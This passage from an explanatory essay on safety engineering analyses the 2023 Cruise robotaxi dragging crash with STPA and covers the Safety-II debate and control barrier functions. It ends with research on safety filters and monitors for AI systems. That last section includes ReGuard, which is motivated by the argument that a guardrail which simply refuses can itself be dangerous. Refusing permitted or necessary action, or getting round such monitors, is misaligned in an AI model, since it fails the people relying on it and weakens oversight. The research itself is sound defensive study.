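In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure. The table goes from the vehicle at the top to the federal regulator at the bottom, the reverse of Rasmussen's order.

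| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Movement of the car | Steer, brake, accelerate | Cameras, lidar, wheel speeds |
| Remote assistance staff, contractors in Arizona | A car that needs help | Guide the car or keep it in place | Video and sound from the car |
| Cruise's engineers | Driving software and maps | Design rules, updates | Test results, data from the cars |
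| Cruise's managers and incident teams | The fleet and the staff | Ground the fleet, set procedures | Severity ratings, messages, photographs |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Public Utilities Commission | Cruise's permission to run driverless cars and charge for rides | Grant, limit or suspend permits | Meetings, video, company reports |
| NHTSA | Vehicle safety across the country | Reporting orders, investigations, recalls | Crash reports, video, meetings |

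The engineers belong to Leveson's development hierarchy, and most of the others belong to her operations hierarchy. The three regulators are under the lawmakers who gave them their powers.

Some of these loops had worked before. Earlier in 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck and a passenger was hurt, the DMV asked the company to scale back its operations.

A control structure also makes it easier to notice who is missing. No row represents a person in the car, because Cruise had permission to operate without one. Koopman argues that the company removed its safety drivers too early, and that someone on board could have prevented the dragging. The structure also shows no one at Cruise with the job of calling an ambulance. A bystander called emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that the company or its contractors did, although the remote staff knew that someone was hurt.

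### Unsafe control actions

The third step takes each command in the table and asks when it would lead to a hazard. STPA recognises four ways in which this can happen. Each has at least one example from the crash:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone or something gives it | The software commands a pullover while a person is underneath the car |
| Nobody gives it | Managers do not ground the fleet after learning that its cars can drag a trapped person |
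| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software brakes too late to avoid a person in its lane |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The software releases the brakes before anyone has established where the person is |

The words after "while", "after" and "before" matter as much as the command, because they give the context that makes it unsafe. For example, pulling over is usually the best thing to do after a minor scrape with another vehicle, because it protects any passengers from a second collision and clears the road for everyone else. Cruise had also faced heavy criticism for cars that stopped and blocked traffic, which Koopman suggests may have influenced the design.

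The industry calls the state at the end of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term implies more than its definition requires, which is only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition addresses the risk of a future crash, but in San Francisco the danger came from the crash that had just happened, and moving the car at all increased that danger.

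Whether the taxi could have avoided hitting the woman in the first place is disputed. Cruise called the impact unavoidable. The taxi's software began to brake a quarter of a second beforehand. Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented it, but she landed in the lane at that moment, so the software would have needed to react instantly.

Exponent also wrote that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the taxi had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with its own figures, which show that the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, leaving about two seconds to recognise the danger and start braking. Exponent's doubt that a human driver would have reacted in time is better supported. Koopman adds that the taxi had been accelerating toward the crosswalk while she was still in its lane, because its software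 predicted that she would have left the lane by the time it arrived.

The next day, Cruise decided not to ground the fleet. According to the Cruise investigation, the safety and engineering teams asked whether the cars should stay off the road until there was a fix for detecting people close to or underneath them. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided that the fleet's overall record did not justify grounding it, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The cars kept driving in California until the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

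### Why the car pulled over

In the last step the analyst explains how each unsafe control action could occur. For the pullover, the explanation begins with the process model.

Cruise had programmed the car to choose its response to a collision partly by where the impact occurred. Just before this impact, the car's body hid most of the woman from the lidar sensors that the collision system used to locate objects. The sensors could detect only a raised leg, bent toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact it was programmed to stop in the outermost lane.

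The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. The process model contained two errors, one about the woman and one about the road. If either had been corrected, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

The car had feedback that could have exposed the first error. One camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Her body held the car back, making a front wheel spin. The mismatch between the wheels then put the car into a degraded state, and it slowed to a halt, although the software had not identified a trapped person. Without that response, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

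The remote staff understood the situation better than the software did but had no time to act on it. According to Cruise's notes, one saw the pedestrian flung onto the hood and heard the bumps, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car had been moving again for up to three seconds. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their approval before it moved again. Waiting would have blocked a lane, but in this case only for a few seconds until someone could look at the video.

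### What testing the parts would miss

If Cruise's engineers had tested the pullover function on its own, they would have given it a report of a minor side impact and checked whether the car moved smoothly to the edge of the road and stopped. On 2 October the function received such a report and, apart from the error in the map, did what its designers intended. A faster pullover would have scored better in the test but left even less time for anyone to intervene.

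A separate test of the collision detector would have been more useful. The engineers could have staged a thousand impacts and counted how often the detector chose the wrong side of the car. But this count would have treated all mistakes as equal. Confusing a frontal impact with a side impact is much more serious if the car then drives off, and the count doesn't reflect what the car does next.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. That conclusion depends on a narrow meaning of "fault", since the detector's output was wrong and the map contained an error. An engineer from the component tradition can reasonably call both problems defects, and better tests might have caught them. Koopman uses the ISO 21448 term "functional insufficiency".

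But no detector will be right every time. Cruise's rule for side impacts allowed a single error by the detector to set a car moving with a person underneath it, a danger that came from how the parts worked together. To find it by testing, engineers would have needed to combine a person thrown from another vehicle, a blocked lidar, a bad map and a car that moves off immediately. Some of Cruise's staff said that expecting the car to have predicted such a sequence was an "insane hypothetical".

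An analyst using STPA can derive a constraint directly from the hazard of moving with a person underneath, without predicting the sequence: after hitting anything that could be a person, the car must stay still until someone has confirmed that nobody is trapped. The software already had the information needed to apply this rule. Its collision system treated every object other than a vehicle or something similarly large as a possible person, including objects it could not identify. Exponent itself concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

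A team working in 2022 might not have written down this constraint, even though it looks obvious now, and managers worried about blocked traffic might not have accepted it.

### What the regulators knew

The same method applies higher up the control structure. A regulator controls a fleet mainly through permits, orders and recalls. An unsafe control action at this level would be to leave a permit in force while the cars have a dangerous behaviour. The loss scenario again involves a wrong process model, because the regulator mistakenly believes that the taxi hit the woman, stopped and stayed there.

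Information about the accident moved slowly through the company. The remote staff had seen or heard parts of it, and a contractor at the scene found blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the taxi, but Cruise's incident team first rated the crash as minor. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer worked out from the car's data that it had moved with the woman underneath, and he told his colleagues. By that morning more than 100 employees knew. The Cruise investigation found no sign that anyone had talked to the remote staff about the accident until an internal review weeks later.

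Cruise met NHTSA at 10:30 that morning. Its employees planned to play a video of the whole accident and wait for questions. At their preparatory meeting, a company lawyer had called the car's second movement the biggest issue. During the call, the internet connection kept interrupting the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, so the regulator had the evidence within a day.

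Cruise's written reports to NHTSA were worse. NHTSA requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise's first report, filed within a day, left out the dragging. The second, which a paralegal filed on 10 October without anyone reviewing it, stated that there were no updates. Cruise first described the dragging in a written report on 3 November, a month after the crash, according to the consent order it later signed with NHTSA.

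It is less clear what Cruise showed the DMV. The DMV said that on 3 October Cruise showed it video of only part of the accident, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise's employees said they had played the full video or tried to. Quinn Emanuel could not establish for certain which video the DMV saw, and did not interview anyone from the DMV. According to Koopman's timeline, Cruise shared the full video with the DMV in meetings between 13 and 16 October. The DMV suspended the permit about a week later.

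Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead. The law firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, so outsiders may want more proof. A control analysis does not have to settle whether the omission was deliberate, because the regulator gets the same incomplete picture either way. But a regulator choosing a remedy does need to know, because better forms and training may fix an honest mistake, while the regulator needs inspections or access to the company's data if the company is hiding facts.

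Poor feedback doesn't explain everything either. The managers knew about the dragging when they decided to keep the fleet on the road. They could have stopped the cars, and they had a fairly accurate model of what had happened, but they gave more weight to the fleet's overall record. In Ashby's terms, the problem was the goal, and more information would probably not have changed the outcome.

The remedies covered both the cars and the company's reporting. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars about a month after the crash to update their software. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and to give NHTSA a plan for complying with the agency's reporting rules. Insurance Journal (2024) adds that Cruise had to submit regular reports on its operations and meet with the agency every quarter.

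## The case for adaptive capacity over fixed constraints

Cruise's remote staff knew within seconds that the taxi had hit someone, while the software followed a rule written for a different kind of collision. Researchers in resilience engineering, a school of safety research, regard such mismatches as normal in complex systems. They argue that designers cannot foresee every situation, so a system stays safe mostly because people notice when the plan no longer fits and do something else. *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021) names Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Sidney Dekker among those who developed the field. Leveson now disagrees with them, but in 2006 she edited an early book on the subject with Hollnagel and Woods.

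### Studying ordinary work

If a medical procedure goes wrong once in 10,000 times, the hospital will investigate that failure in detail and ignore the other 9,999 cases. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), a white paper on healthcare, calls this habit Safety-I. The paper's alternative, Safety-II, aims to make as many things as possible go right, so it starts by studying how things already go right.

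According to the white paper, staff constantly adjust their work. A guideline on headache or asthma may be fifty pages or longer, and an emergency doctor who read and applied all of it for every patient would have almost no time left for treatment. Some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies in force. The white paper calls the job these documents describe "work-as-imagined" and what staff actually do "work-as-done".

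The same adjustments produce both good and bad outcomes. A doctor who skims the guideline usually treats the patient correctly but occasionally misses an important paragraph. Managers who suppress the skimming will also lose the successes. Hollnagel and his co-authors conclude that "safety cannot be managed by imposing constraints on normal work". They even list Leveson's STAMP among the Safety-I models, because its users also reason backward from an accident to its causes.

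Hollnagel and colleagues make concessions that narrow this claim a good deal. They accept that most adverse events are simple enough for the older methods, and that aviation, mining and manufacturing need fewer adjustments than hospitals do. An airline can cancel a flight in bad weather, for example, but an emergency department can't postpone its patients. Hollnagel and colleagues also call the two views complementary, which is hard to reconcile with the sentence about constraints.

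### How small variations combine

Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is used to look for combinations of ordinary adjustments that could cause harm. Leveson describes a hospital case that shows what it might find. A nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery. She had never given it in similar cases, and no harm had followed. This operation was new to the hospital and required the drug, but nobody had told her. The doctor's handover didn't cover the drug, the electronic record didn't specify whose job it was, and everyone assumed somebody else had done it.

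An analyst using FRAM first lists the functions involved, such as planning the operation, handing over the patient, giving drugs and operating. For each one, she records what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what resources it uses, what controls it and what time limits apply. She then asks how each function varies on a normal day. Handovers, for example, probably get shorter when the ward is busy, and staff stop asking questions whose answers have never mattered.

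The analyst then traces how the variations affect each other. A short handover is harmless while every operation needs the usual preparation, but it becomes dangerous once the surgeons change what the preparation must include. Hollnagel calls this "resonance", a term from physics, where small vibrations can reinforce each other. Finally, the analyst looks for ways to dampen the harmful combination, perhaps by having the surgeon announce any change at the handover. She also looks for ways to strengthen useful variation, such as a nurse's habit of asking about unfamiliar operations.

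FRAM suits this case well because it doesn't require a broken part or a rule violation. But even a few functions can combine in many ways, so the analyst needs some idea of what harm to avoid before she can choose which combinations to study. In practice, that idea is very close to what Leveson calls a hazard.

### Stretching at the limits

Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, studies what happens when events exceed a system's limits. A brittle system works well up to its limits and then suddenly collapses. *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* gives the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 as an example. Woods calls the opposite of brittleness graceful extensibility, the capacity to stretch when a surprise pushes a system past what its designers planned for. He argues that every system needs some of this capacity because resources are finite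 and the world keeps changing.

Suppose two hospitals each have thirty emergency beds. When a thirty-first patient arrives, one leaves her in a corridor, while the other calls in extra nurses, moves stable patients to a ward and opens a recovery room. The second hospital can do this only because someone had already arranged for the staff and space, which looked like waste on an ordinary day. Woods (2019) makes the point more generally in a set of slides, writing that responding to surprise "requires preparatory investments".

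Researchers studying high-reliability organisations (HROs) reached similar conclusions by watching people at work. In the 1980s a group at Berkeley studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents, including US Navy aircraft carriers. Routine work on a flight deck follows strict drills, but a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing. The organisational theorist Karl Weick and his colleagues described such organisations as preoccupied with small signs of failure and willing to let the person who knows most decide, regardless of rank.

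Leveson points out that the researchers defined HROs by their low accident rates, which doesn't show that the practices they admired caused those rates. She adds that organisations which followed HRO principles "religiously" had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, and cites the reports on the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Her sample is also selective because it leaves out organisations that followed the principles and had no disaster.

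### Perrow's darker view

The American sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better management could solve the problem. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he assessed technologies by two properties. Interactive complexity means that a system's parts affect each other in ways that operators neither expect nor see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly that nobody has time to think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a timetable error can be fixed later. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that such a system will eventually have an accident whatever its managers do. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

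Perrow argued against relying on good management to keep complex, tightly coupled systems safe. People running a complex system need the freedom to improvise on the spot, but tight coupling leaves no time for improvisation, so they must also be drilled to obey a central plan. Researchers who study high-reliability organizations (HROs) replied that an aircraft carrier crew manages both by switching between them as conditions change. Perrow's remedy was to give up some technologies, including nuclear power, whereas Leveson and the resilience researchers think more effort will make them acceptably safe.

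Charles Perrow's normal accident theory gives no accident rate, so neither a long safe record nor a single disaster can settle whether it is right. The record of airliners, which he considered complex and tightly coupled, at least shows how far people can reduce the rate.

### A landing on the Hudson

On 15 January 2009 US Airways flight 1549 took off from LaGuardia airport in New York. It was an Airbus A320, the same type that had crashed at Warsaw. At about 2,800 feet it flew into a flock of geese, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The checklist for this emergency assumed that the engines had failed at high altitude, leaving plenty of time to try restarting them.

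Within seconds of hitting the birds, the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that generates electricity, although the checklist put this step much later. He landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike, before the crew could finish the checklist, and all 155 people on board survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board judged the early start critical because it kept the electrical power on, which allowed the flight computers to keep protecting the aircraft from a stall, the sudden loss of lift when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle.

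An engineer from the component school would see a common-cause failure, in which one flock disabled two engines meant to back each other up. She would probably ask for engines that can survive heavier birds. Hollnagel would call the checklist work-as-imagined and say the airline should find out how its pilots use checklists on ordinary flights. Woods would say that the crew adapted beyond the limits of the checklist. An HRO researcher would look at the teamwork, since the first officer worked through the checklist while the captain flew, and the controller offered runways but left the choice to the captain. Perrow might answer that another crew will one day hit a similar flock at night over a city.

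On Leveson's view, the design would deserve much of the credit. Sullenberger could see from the cockpit instruments what he had lost, and he had a working switch to restore power. The software enforced one constraint, that the aircraft must not stall, and left him free to choose where to land. This reading explains why his improvisation could succeed, but the design alone would not have been enough, because nobody had written an adequate procedure for losing both engines at that height.

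### Leveson's reply

Leveson objected in 2020 that Safety-I is a straw man, and she called Safety-II "a giant step backward". In 40 years she had never met an engineer who believed that designers could foresee everything, and engineers commonly talk about "unknown unknowns". Engineers also don't wait for accidents before acting. Hospitals, for instance, sterilise their instruments before anyone catches an infection.

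Leveson later extended the argument to healthcare. She complains that "things that go right" could include patients enjoying their meals. This is a little unfair, because the white paper specifies "intended and acceptable outcomes". Her underlying point, that a hospital may treat more patients successfully and also harm more of them, is better. She also accuses HRO researchers of confusing safety with reliability, a distinction she also draws for valves.

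Her most substantial objection is that people can learn only a limited amount from success. Engineers already know why a car normally stops, because they designed the brakes. Aviation and nuclear power collect extensive data from normal operations, partly to check that the designers' assumptions still hold. But a run of successes reveals little about conditions that haven't yet occurred. Operators used the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw gave a patient a massive overdose. Staff who skip a step without harm may also conclude that skipping it is safe.

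Leveson also denies that constraints prevent adaptation, since performance may vary freely inside safe limits. Engineers keep people in systems because people can handle surprises. Following Rasmussen, she says these people need a way to notice that something is wrong, accurate information in time to use it, and some means of intervening. The operators at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011 were highly trained, but the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement, leaving them without instruments or effective controls.

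A constraint can also cause deaths. Locked cockpit doors keep hijackers out, but on a Germanwings flight in 2015 the locked door kept the captain out while his co-pilot flew the aircraft into a mountain. Leveson would still lock the door, because she considers an attack from the cabin much more likely.

Her own evidence supports Hollnagel's claim that things happen in the same way regardless of the outcome, though she can't see what he could mean by it. The nurse who left out the drug had done exactly the same before earlier, successful operations. An investigator who looked only for unusual behaviour would have found nothing wrong with the nurse's actions.

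### What the resilience school can answer

*Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020) appeared before Leveson's first paper on Safety-III but already agreed with her in part. It recommends "guided adaptability", which builds on central control rather than replacing it. Because variation is inevitable, safety staff should help people vary their work safely, rather than forbid variation or encourage it for its own sake. They can do this, for example, by keeping spare capacity and agreeing when to give up production as work nears a safety limit.

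The paper's main criticism is that when organisations rely on control alone, each incident produces another rule, until nobody can follow all of them and still do the job. Staff work around the rules and hide it. In Leveson's terms, the constraints have cut off the feedback that the controller needs. This is the school's best argument, because it uses her own theory to explain how adding constraints can make a system less safe.

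She would call this bad control, and she gives similar examples. When employers reward groups for reporting the fewest incidents, staff hide the minor ones and serious accidents increase. Lawton (2018), in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, likewise argues that hospitals' failure to apply the systems thinking behind Safety-I is not a reason to dismiss it. Supporters of Safety-II could say the same when a hospital applies it badly, so this defence doesn't show which approach is better.

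### Can designers know the limits in advance?

Much of the quarrel between Leveson and resilience researchers is about tone and history, but they also disagree about how much a design can control. Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020), a blog post written during one of Leveson's workshops, summarises her position as requiring the design itself to contain the controls that make a system safe, so that an accident always points to a design error. Resilience researchers expect every design to meet situations that its controls do not cover, because designers can enforce a limit only if they know where it is.

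Leveson concedes Rasmussen's point that people usually discover the limits of safe operation only by crossing them, and adds that even then they may not notice if nothing bad happens. She uses this to show that people learn poorly from success, but it also counts against the hope of writing down all the limits beforehand.

Leveson's position holds up best for limits that follow directly from a hazard. Nobody needs experience to know that an airliner must not stall or that a car must not drive off with a person underneath it. In Leveson's own hospital example, the tubing connectors for drugs, oxygen and liquid food have different shapes, so even an exhausted nurse can't join the wrong two, and the constraint doesn't stop the nurse from doing anything useful.

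How short a handover can safely be depends on the patient, the staff on duty and the operation planned, and it may change when a surgeon adopts a new technique. A fixed rule will be too strict on most days and too loose on a few. Hospitals seem to have more limits like this than airliners do, which may be why Leveson takes her model of success from aviation while Hollnagel finds his strongest examples in emergency departments. Safety engineers should build constant limits into the design, but for limits that vary with circumstances they will have to rely much more on the judgement of the people doing the work.

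### Does Safety-II reduce harm?

Evidence that Safety-II programmes prevent injuries or deaths is thin. *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022), a position paper, argues that companies were being sold these ideas before researchers had examined them properly. It describes itself as the first academic challenge its author knew of to the "New View" of safety, the family of theories that includes Safety-II. *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, De Vos and Sujan, 2022) was still treating its use in hospitals as a problem seven years after the white paper. *From HRO to HRE* (Guttman, Konwinski and colleagues, 2026) describes the experience of two health systems that adopted resilience engineering. Accounts like this can show that a programme is workable, but without a comparison group they can't separate its effect from other changes.

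Counting successes seems to make improvement harder to demonstrate, although the white paper claims the opposite. If a hospital cuts its failures from ten to five per 100,000 procedures, its successes rise from 99,990 to 99,995. Both counts contain the same information, but the improvement is much harder to see in the count of successes. Measuring something frequent, such as how often nurses have to work around missing equipment, would be more useful, but the hospital would then have to show that fewer workarounds mean fewer injured patients.

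The established approach also has gaps. Provan and colleagues report that there is no compelling evidence that safety professionals improve their organisations' safety. Leveson credits system safety engineering with aviation's extremely low accident rates, but she infers this from the industry's history, during which engines, navigation and training also improved. Aven (2022), in *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, adds that there is little about risk in the literature on all three approaches. Without some estimate of risk, a hospital with money for either new connectors or extra nurses has no clear way to choose.

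### Does autonomy add adaptive capacity?

Woods has warned since 1987 that autonomous systems are brittle. He finds that they are more brittle than their owners realise, but fail less often because people compensate for their weaknesses. Developers tend to reply that the next advance in AI or control theory will remove the problem. If Woods is right, a machine's good record when working with people overstates how well it would do alone, because its weaknesses would remain with no one to compensate for them.

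Hollnagel and colleagues similarly hold that technology can run by itself only where designers have completely specified its surroundings, and Provan's paper states that only people can adapt to a complex and changing world. But the German research organisation Fraunhofer argues in *The Story of Resilience, Part 3* (2022) that engineers must design machines that adapt by themselves, as brains do. Woods also allows for this, since he thinks engineers can build graceful extensibility into systems with autonomous parts.

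Leveson largely sides with the resilience school here. She attributes the push to remove airline pilots to cost and a pilot shortage, and says safety is the main reason the FAA resists single-pilot cockpits. But the Hudson landing shows that automation can also add adaptive capacity. The stall protection took over one task a computer could do well, so the captain could concentrate on finding somewhere to land.

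An autonomous component reduces a system's adaptive capacity when it takes away people's means to intervene. Hollnagel's white paper cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 warning that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator with the tasks they can't automate. At Cruise, some of those tasks went to contractors in Arizona. In one accident, they connected to the taxi after it had started moving again with a woman underneath.

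## The case for mathematical guarantees

The stall protection on the Hudson flight enforced one limit, whatever the captain did with his controls. Control theorists want a proof that such limits will hold. They call a system safe if it starts inside a certain set of states and never leaves it. If a reliable mechanism keeps the system inside that set, engineers can let a neural network do the ordinary work without having to understand the network.

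*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the mathematician Mitio Nagumo, who established in the 1940s the conditions under which a system can never leave a given set. Other mathematicians rediscovered his result several times.

### A car and an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s toward a stationary obstacle and can brake at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate, or 400 / 12 = 33.3 m. If the obstacle is 30 m away, the car has not yet hit it, but braking can no longer prevent the collision. The safe set therefore contains only the collision-free states from which the car can still stop in time.

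A function h describes this set. Let D be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the braking rate:

h = D − v² / (2b)

The car is in the safe set when h ≥ 0, where h is the spare distance. A car 73.3 m from the obstacle has 40 m to spare. The first hazard in the analysis of the Cruise crash, a car too close to a person to stop in time, is the same as h < 0.

If the brakes respond one second after the sensors detect the obstacle, the car covers another 20 m and needs 53.3 m to stop. A car 45 m from the obstacle is then outside the safe set, though it would be inside if the brakes responded at once. Brakes twice as strong would shorten the stopping distance by 16.7 m, less than the 20 m gained by removing the delay. A remote operator who took five seconds to connect would add 100 m.

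### The barrier condition

Nagumo's condition applies only at the boundary, where h = 0. At that point h must not fall any further. A car could satisfy this by driving at full speed until it had no distance to spare and then braking as hard as possible. A control barrier function extends the condition to the whole safe set:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. A simple choice is α(h) = a × h. If a is 0.5 per second, h may fall by at most 20 m per second with 40 m to spare, by at most 5 m per second with 10 m to spare, and not at all with none. The permitted rate shrinks as the car gets closer, so h can approach zero but never cross it.

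For the car with brakes that respond at once, let u be its acceleration, with a negative value for braking. The distance shrinks at speed v and the speed changes at rate u, so h changes at the rate −v(1 + u/b). Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives the highest acceleration the car may use:

u ≤ b(a × h / v − 1)

| Distance at 20 m/s | Spare distance h | Highest permitted acceleration |
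|---|---|---|
| 93.3 m | 60 m | +3 m/s² |
| 73.3 m | 40 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 43.3 m | 10 m | −4.5 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² (full braking) |

With a = 2 per second, the car could hold its speed until it had only 10 m to spare and would then have to brake much more sharply. Both settings are safe in theory. Full braking keeps h constant, so inside the safe set the car always has at least one command that satisfies the condition, which h needs to be a barrier function.

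Noise or an error in the equations may still push a system out of its safe set. Ames and colleagues point out that h is then negative, so the same condition requires h to rise, which brings the system back. This works only if the controls are strong enough. The car in the example would need more than full braking, so its designers should add a few metres to the stopping distance and treat the larger figure as the boundary.

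### Finding the safe set

Few systems have a safe set that can be written in one line of algebra, so reachability analysis uses a computer to find the set. For every state, the computer finds the sequence of commands that keeps the system farthest from failure and records how close it still comes. The states from which the system never fails under those commands form the largest possible safe set. If wind or other people also affect the outcome, the analyst assumes they do the worst they can within stated limits.

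*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tries this on a simulated car on a small race track. The car has a minimum speed, so it can't stay safe by stopping. Five numbers describe its state: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. A grid with 100 values for each number has ten billion points, and a sixth number would multiply that by 100. Calculations on a grid suit systems with few variables and known equations.

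For larger systems, Wang and colleagues prefer to train a neural network to approximate h. The approximation may be good, but it is another learned component. It proves safety only if it has the required properties, which may be hard to check.

Ames and colleagues describe a shortcut: choose one emergency manoeuvre in advance, such as hard braking, and calculate how close the system would come to failure if it began the manoeuvre now. The braking example uses this method. The resulting safe set can be smaller than necessary, because a car that is too close to stop might still be able to swerve.

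### Safety filters and run-time assurance

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine. It has a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, a monitor that checks each proposed command, and a rule for replacing commands that fail the check.

Suppose a neural network drives the car and commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² when the obstacle is 43.3 m away. A filter that switches only at the boundary would allow this for a moment and then brake fully. Wang and colleagues note that such filters restrict the controller least but can make the machine jerk back and forth. A filter based on the barrier condition would instead brake at 4.5 m/s², the permitted command closest to the network's. If the network had commanded braking at 5 m/s², the filter would not change the command.

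Aerospace engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. They verify the much simpler system that can override the neural network, not the network itself. Updating a driverless car restarts its count of test miles, but a proof that holds for any command the network might give still holds after the developer replaces the network.

### What STPA added to the mathematics

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to a hypothetical flight test. A neural network would fly a jet into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a person. A run-time assurance unit would change any command that brought the two aircraft too close together or took the jet out of the test area. A separate monitor would check limits such as speed and angle of attack, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

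The proof behind the assurance unit applies only if the jet starts inside its safe set. STPA led the team to require a check before each test that the jet was far enough from both the lead aircraft and the edge of the test area. The pilot or test engineer might also need to change that edge during the flight. Moving it inward could leave the jet outside the safe set even if it had been flying correctly, so the team decided to allow such changes only while the safety pilot was flying.

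Other problems involved information. The assurance unit relies on reports of the lead aircraft's position, so if a report is wrong, the unit will keep the jet a safe distance from the wrong position. The team therefore required both aircraft to check the reports for implausible values, and the system to tolerate small delays in receiving them. STPA also showed that the control structure needed six more signals, including one to tell the crew which controller was flying the jet.

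The analysis also identified desirable limits that the assurance unit would not enforce. For example, the jet should avoid the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft and stay where the safety pilot can see the lead. A command that prevents a collision might violate either limit. The team required the safety pilot to know this and decide when to intervene. If the assurance unit failed, it had to send an error signal that automatically gave the pilot control.

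None of these findings contradicts the mathematics. Most concern whether its assumptions will hold in practice, and a careful control theorist might have found several by checking each assumption. The flight test was only a proposal, so there is no record of whether the requirements would have prevented an accident.

### From cars to conversations

A language model's answer can make a later accident hard to avoid, just as braking too late can. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a child who asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. If the chatbot tells the child to microwave the corn in a bowl, the child may use a metal one. Nothing in the text is harmful, but the chatbot could have prevented the danger by specifying a microwave-safe bowl.

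Bajcsy and Fisac model the conversation as a game. The AI chooses its outputs to stay as far as possible from failure, while an imaginary opponent chooses the worst human responses that the designers consider possible. A state is safe if the AI can avoid failure against this opponent. They prove that a filter will keep the interaction safe with any language model if the interaction starts in a safe state, the monitor predicts correctly, and people respond only in ways the designers considered possible.

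Those limits are hard to choose. If designers allow for every possible response, the chatbot can hardly recommend anything. If they rule out reckless behaviour, the theorem doesn't cover a reckless user. The theorem also defines failure by the AI's internal picture of the situation, which Leveson calls the process model, so the guarantee protects the person only if that picture is accurate. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that an AI system may not detect psychological harm, and they expect learned filters to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

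### A filter that recovers

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a filter of this kind called ReGuard. Most AI guardrails detect a dangerous output and block it. Pandya and colleagues object that blocking can be dangerous too, because a car heading for an obstacle will hit it if the AI refuses to steer. They trained a small language model in simulation to predict danger and choose actions that avoid it.

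In the driving test, the model received a written description of a vehicle and the obstacles around it, and chose whether to turn left, turn right or go straight. The table shows how often several controllers reached the goal or failed when they drove on their own:

| Controller | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference filter with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
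| Model trained on an AI's judgement of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard did much better than the untrained models, though newer ones might narrow the gap. It still failed in almost one in five runs of a simple simulation. Its monitor also overestimated ReGuard's ability to recover, flagging only 56% of the actions that led to states from which the recovery policy failed.

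The most useful result came from another monitor, which Pandya and colleagues trained to flag actions that would cause a collision on the next step. Its warnings came too late, so pairing it with a good recovery policy hardly improved the success rate. The monitor wrongly classified a car 30 m from an obstacle as safe because the car had not yet hit anything.

The other tests are weaker evidence. In an online shop, ReGuard had to keep a shopping cart under $50 by removing items before checkout. It succeeded in seven of eight cases, as did GPT-4o. In a third test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. Its advice reduced failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the reduction was smaller, from 67.8% to 57.1%. The researchers had given ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, so this tested only whether it could persuade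 the driver.

ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions cause harm, and it learns one fixed definition of failure. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) addresses the second limitation with a single filter that takes its constraints from written instructions while it runs. This is more flexible, but someone still has to show that the filter interprets the instructions correctly.

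### A bound for agents that use tools

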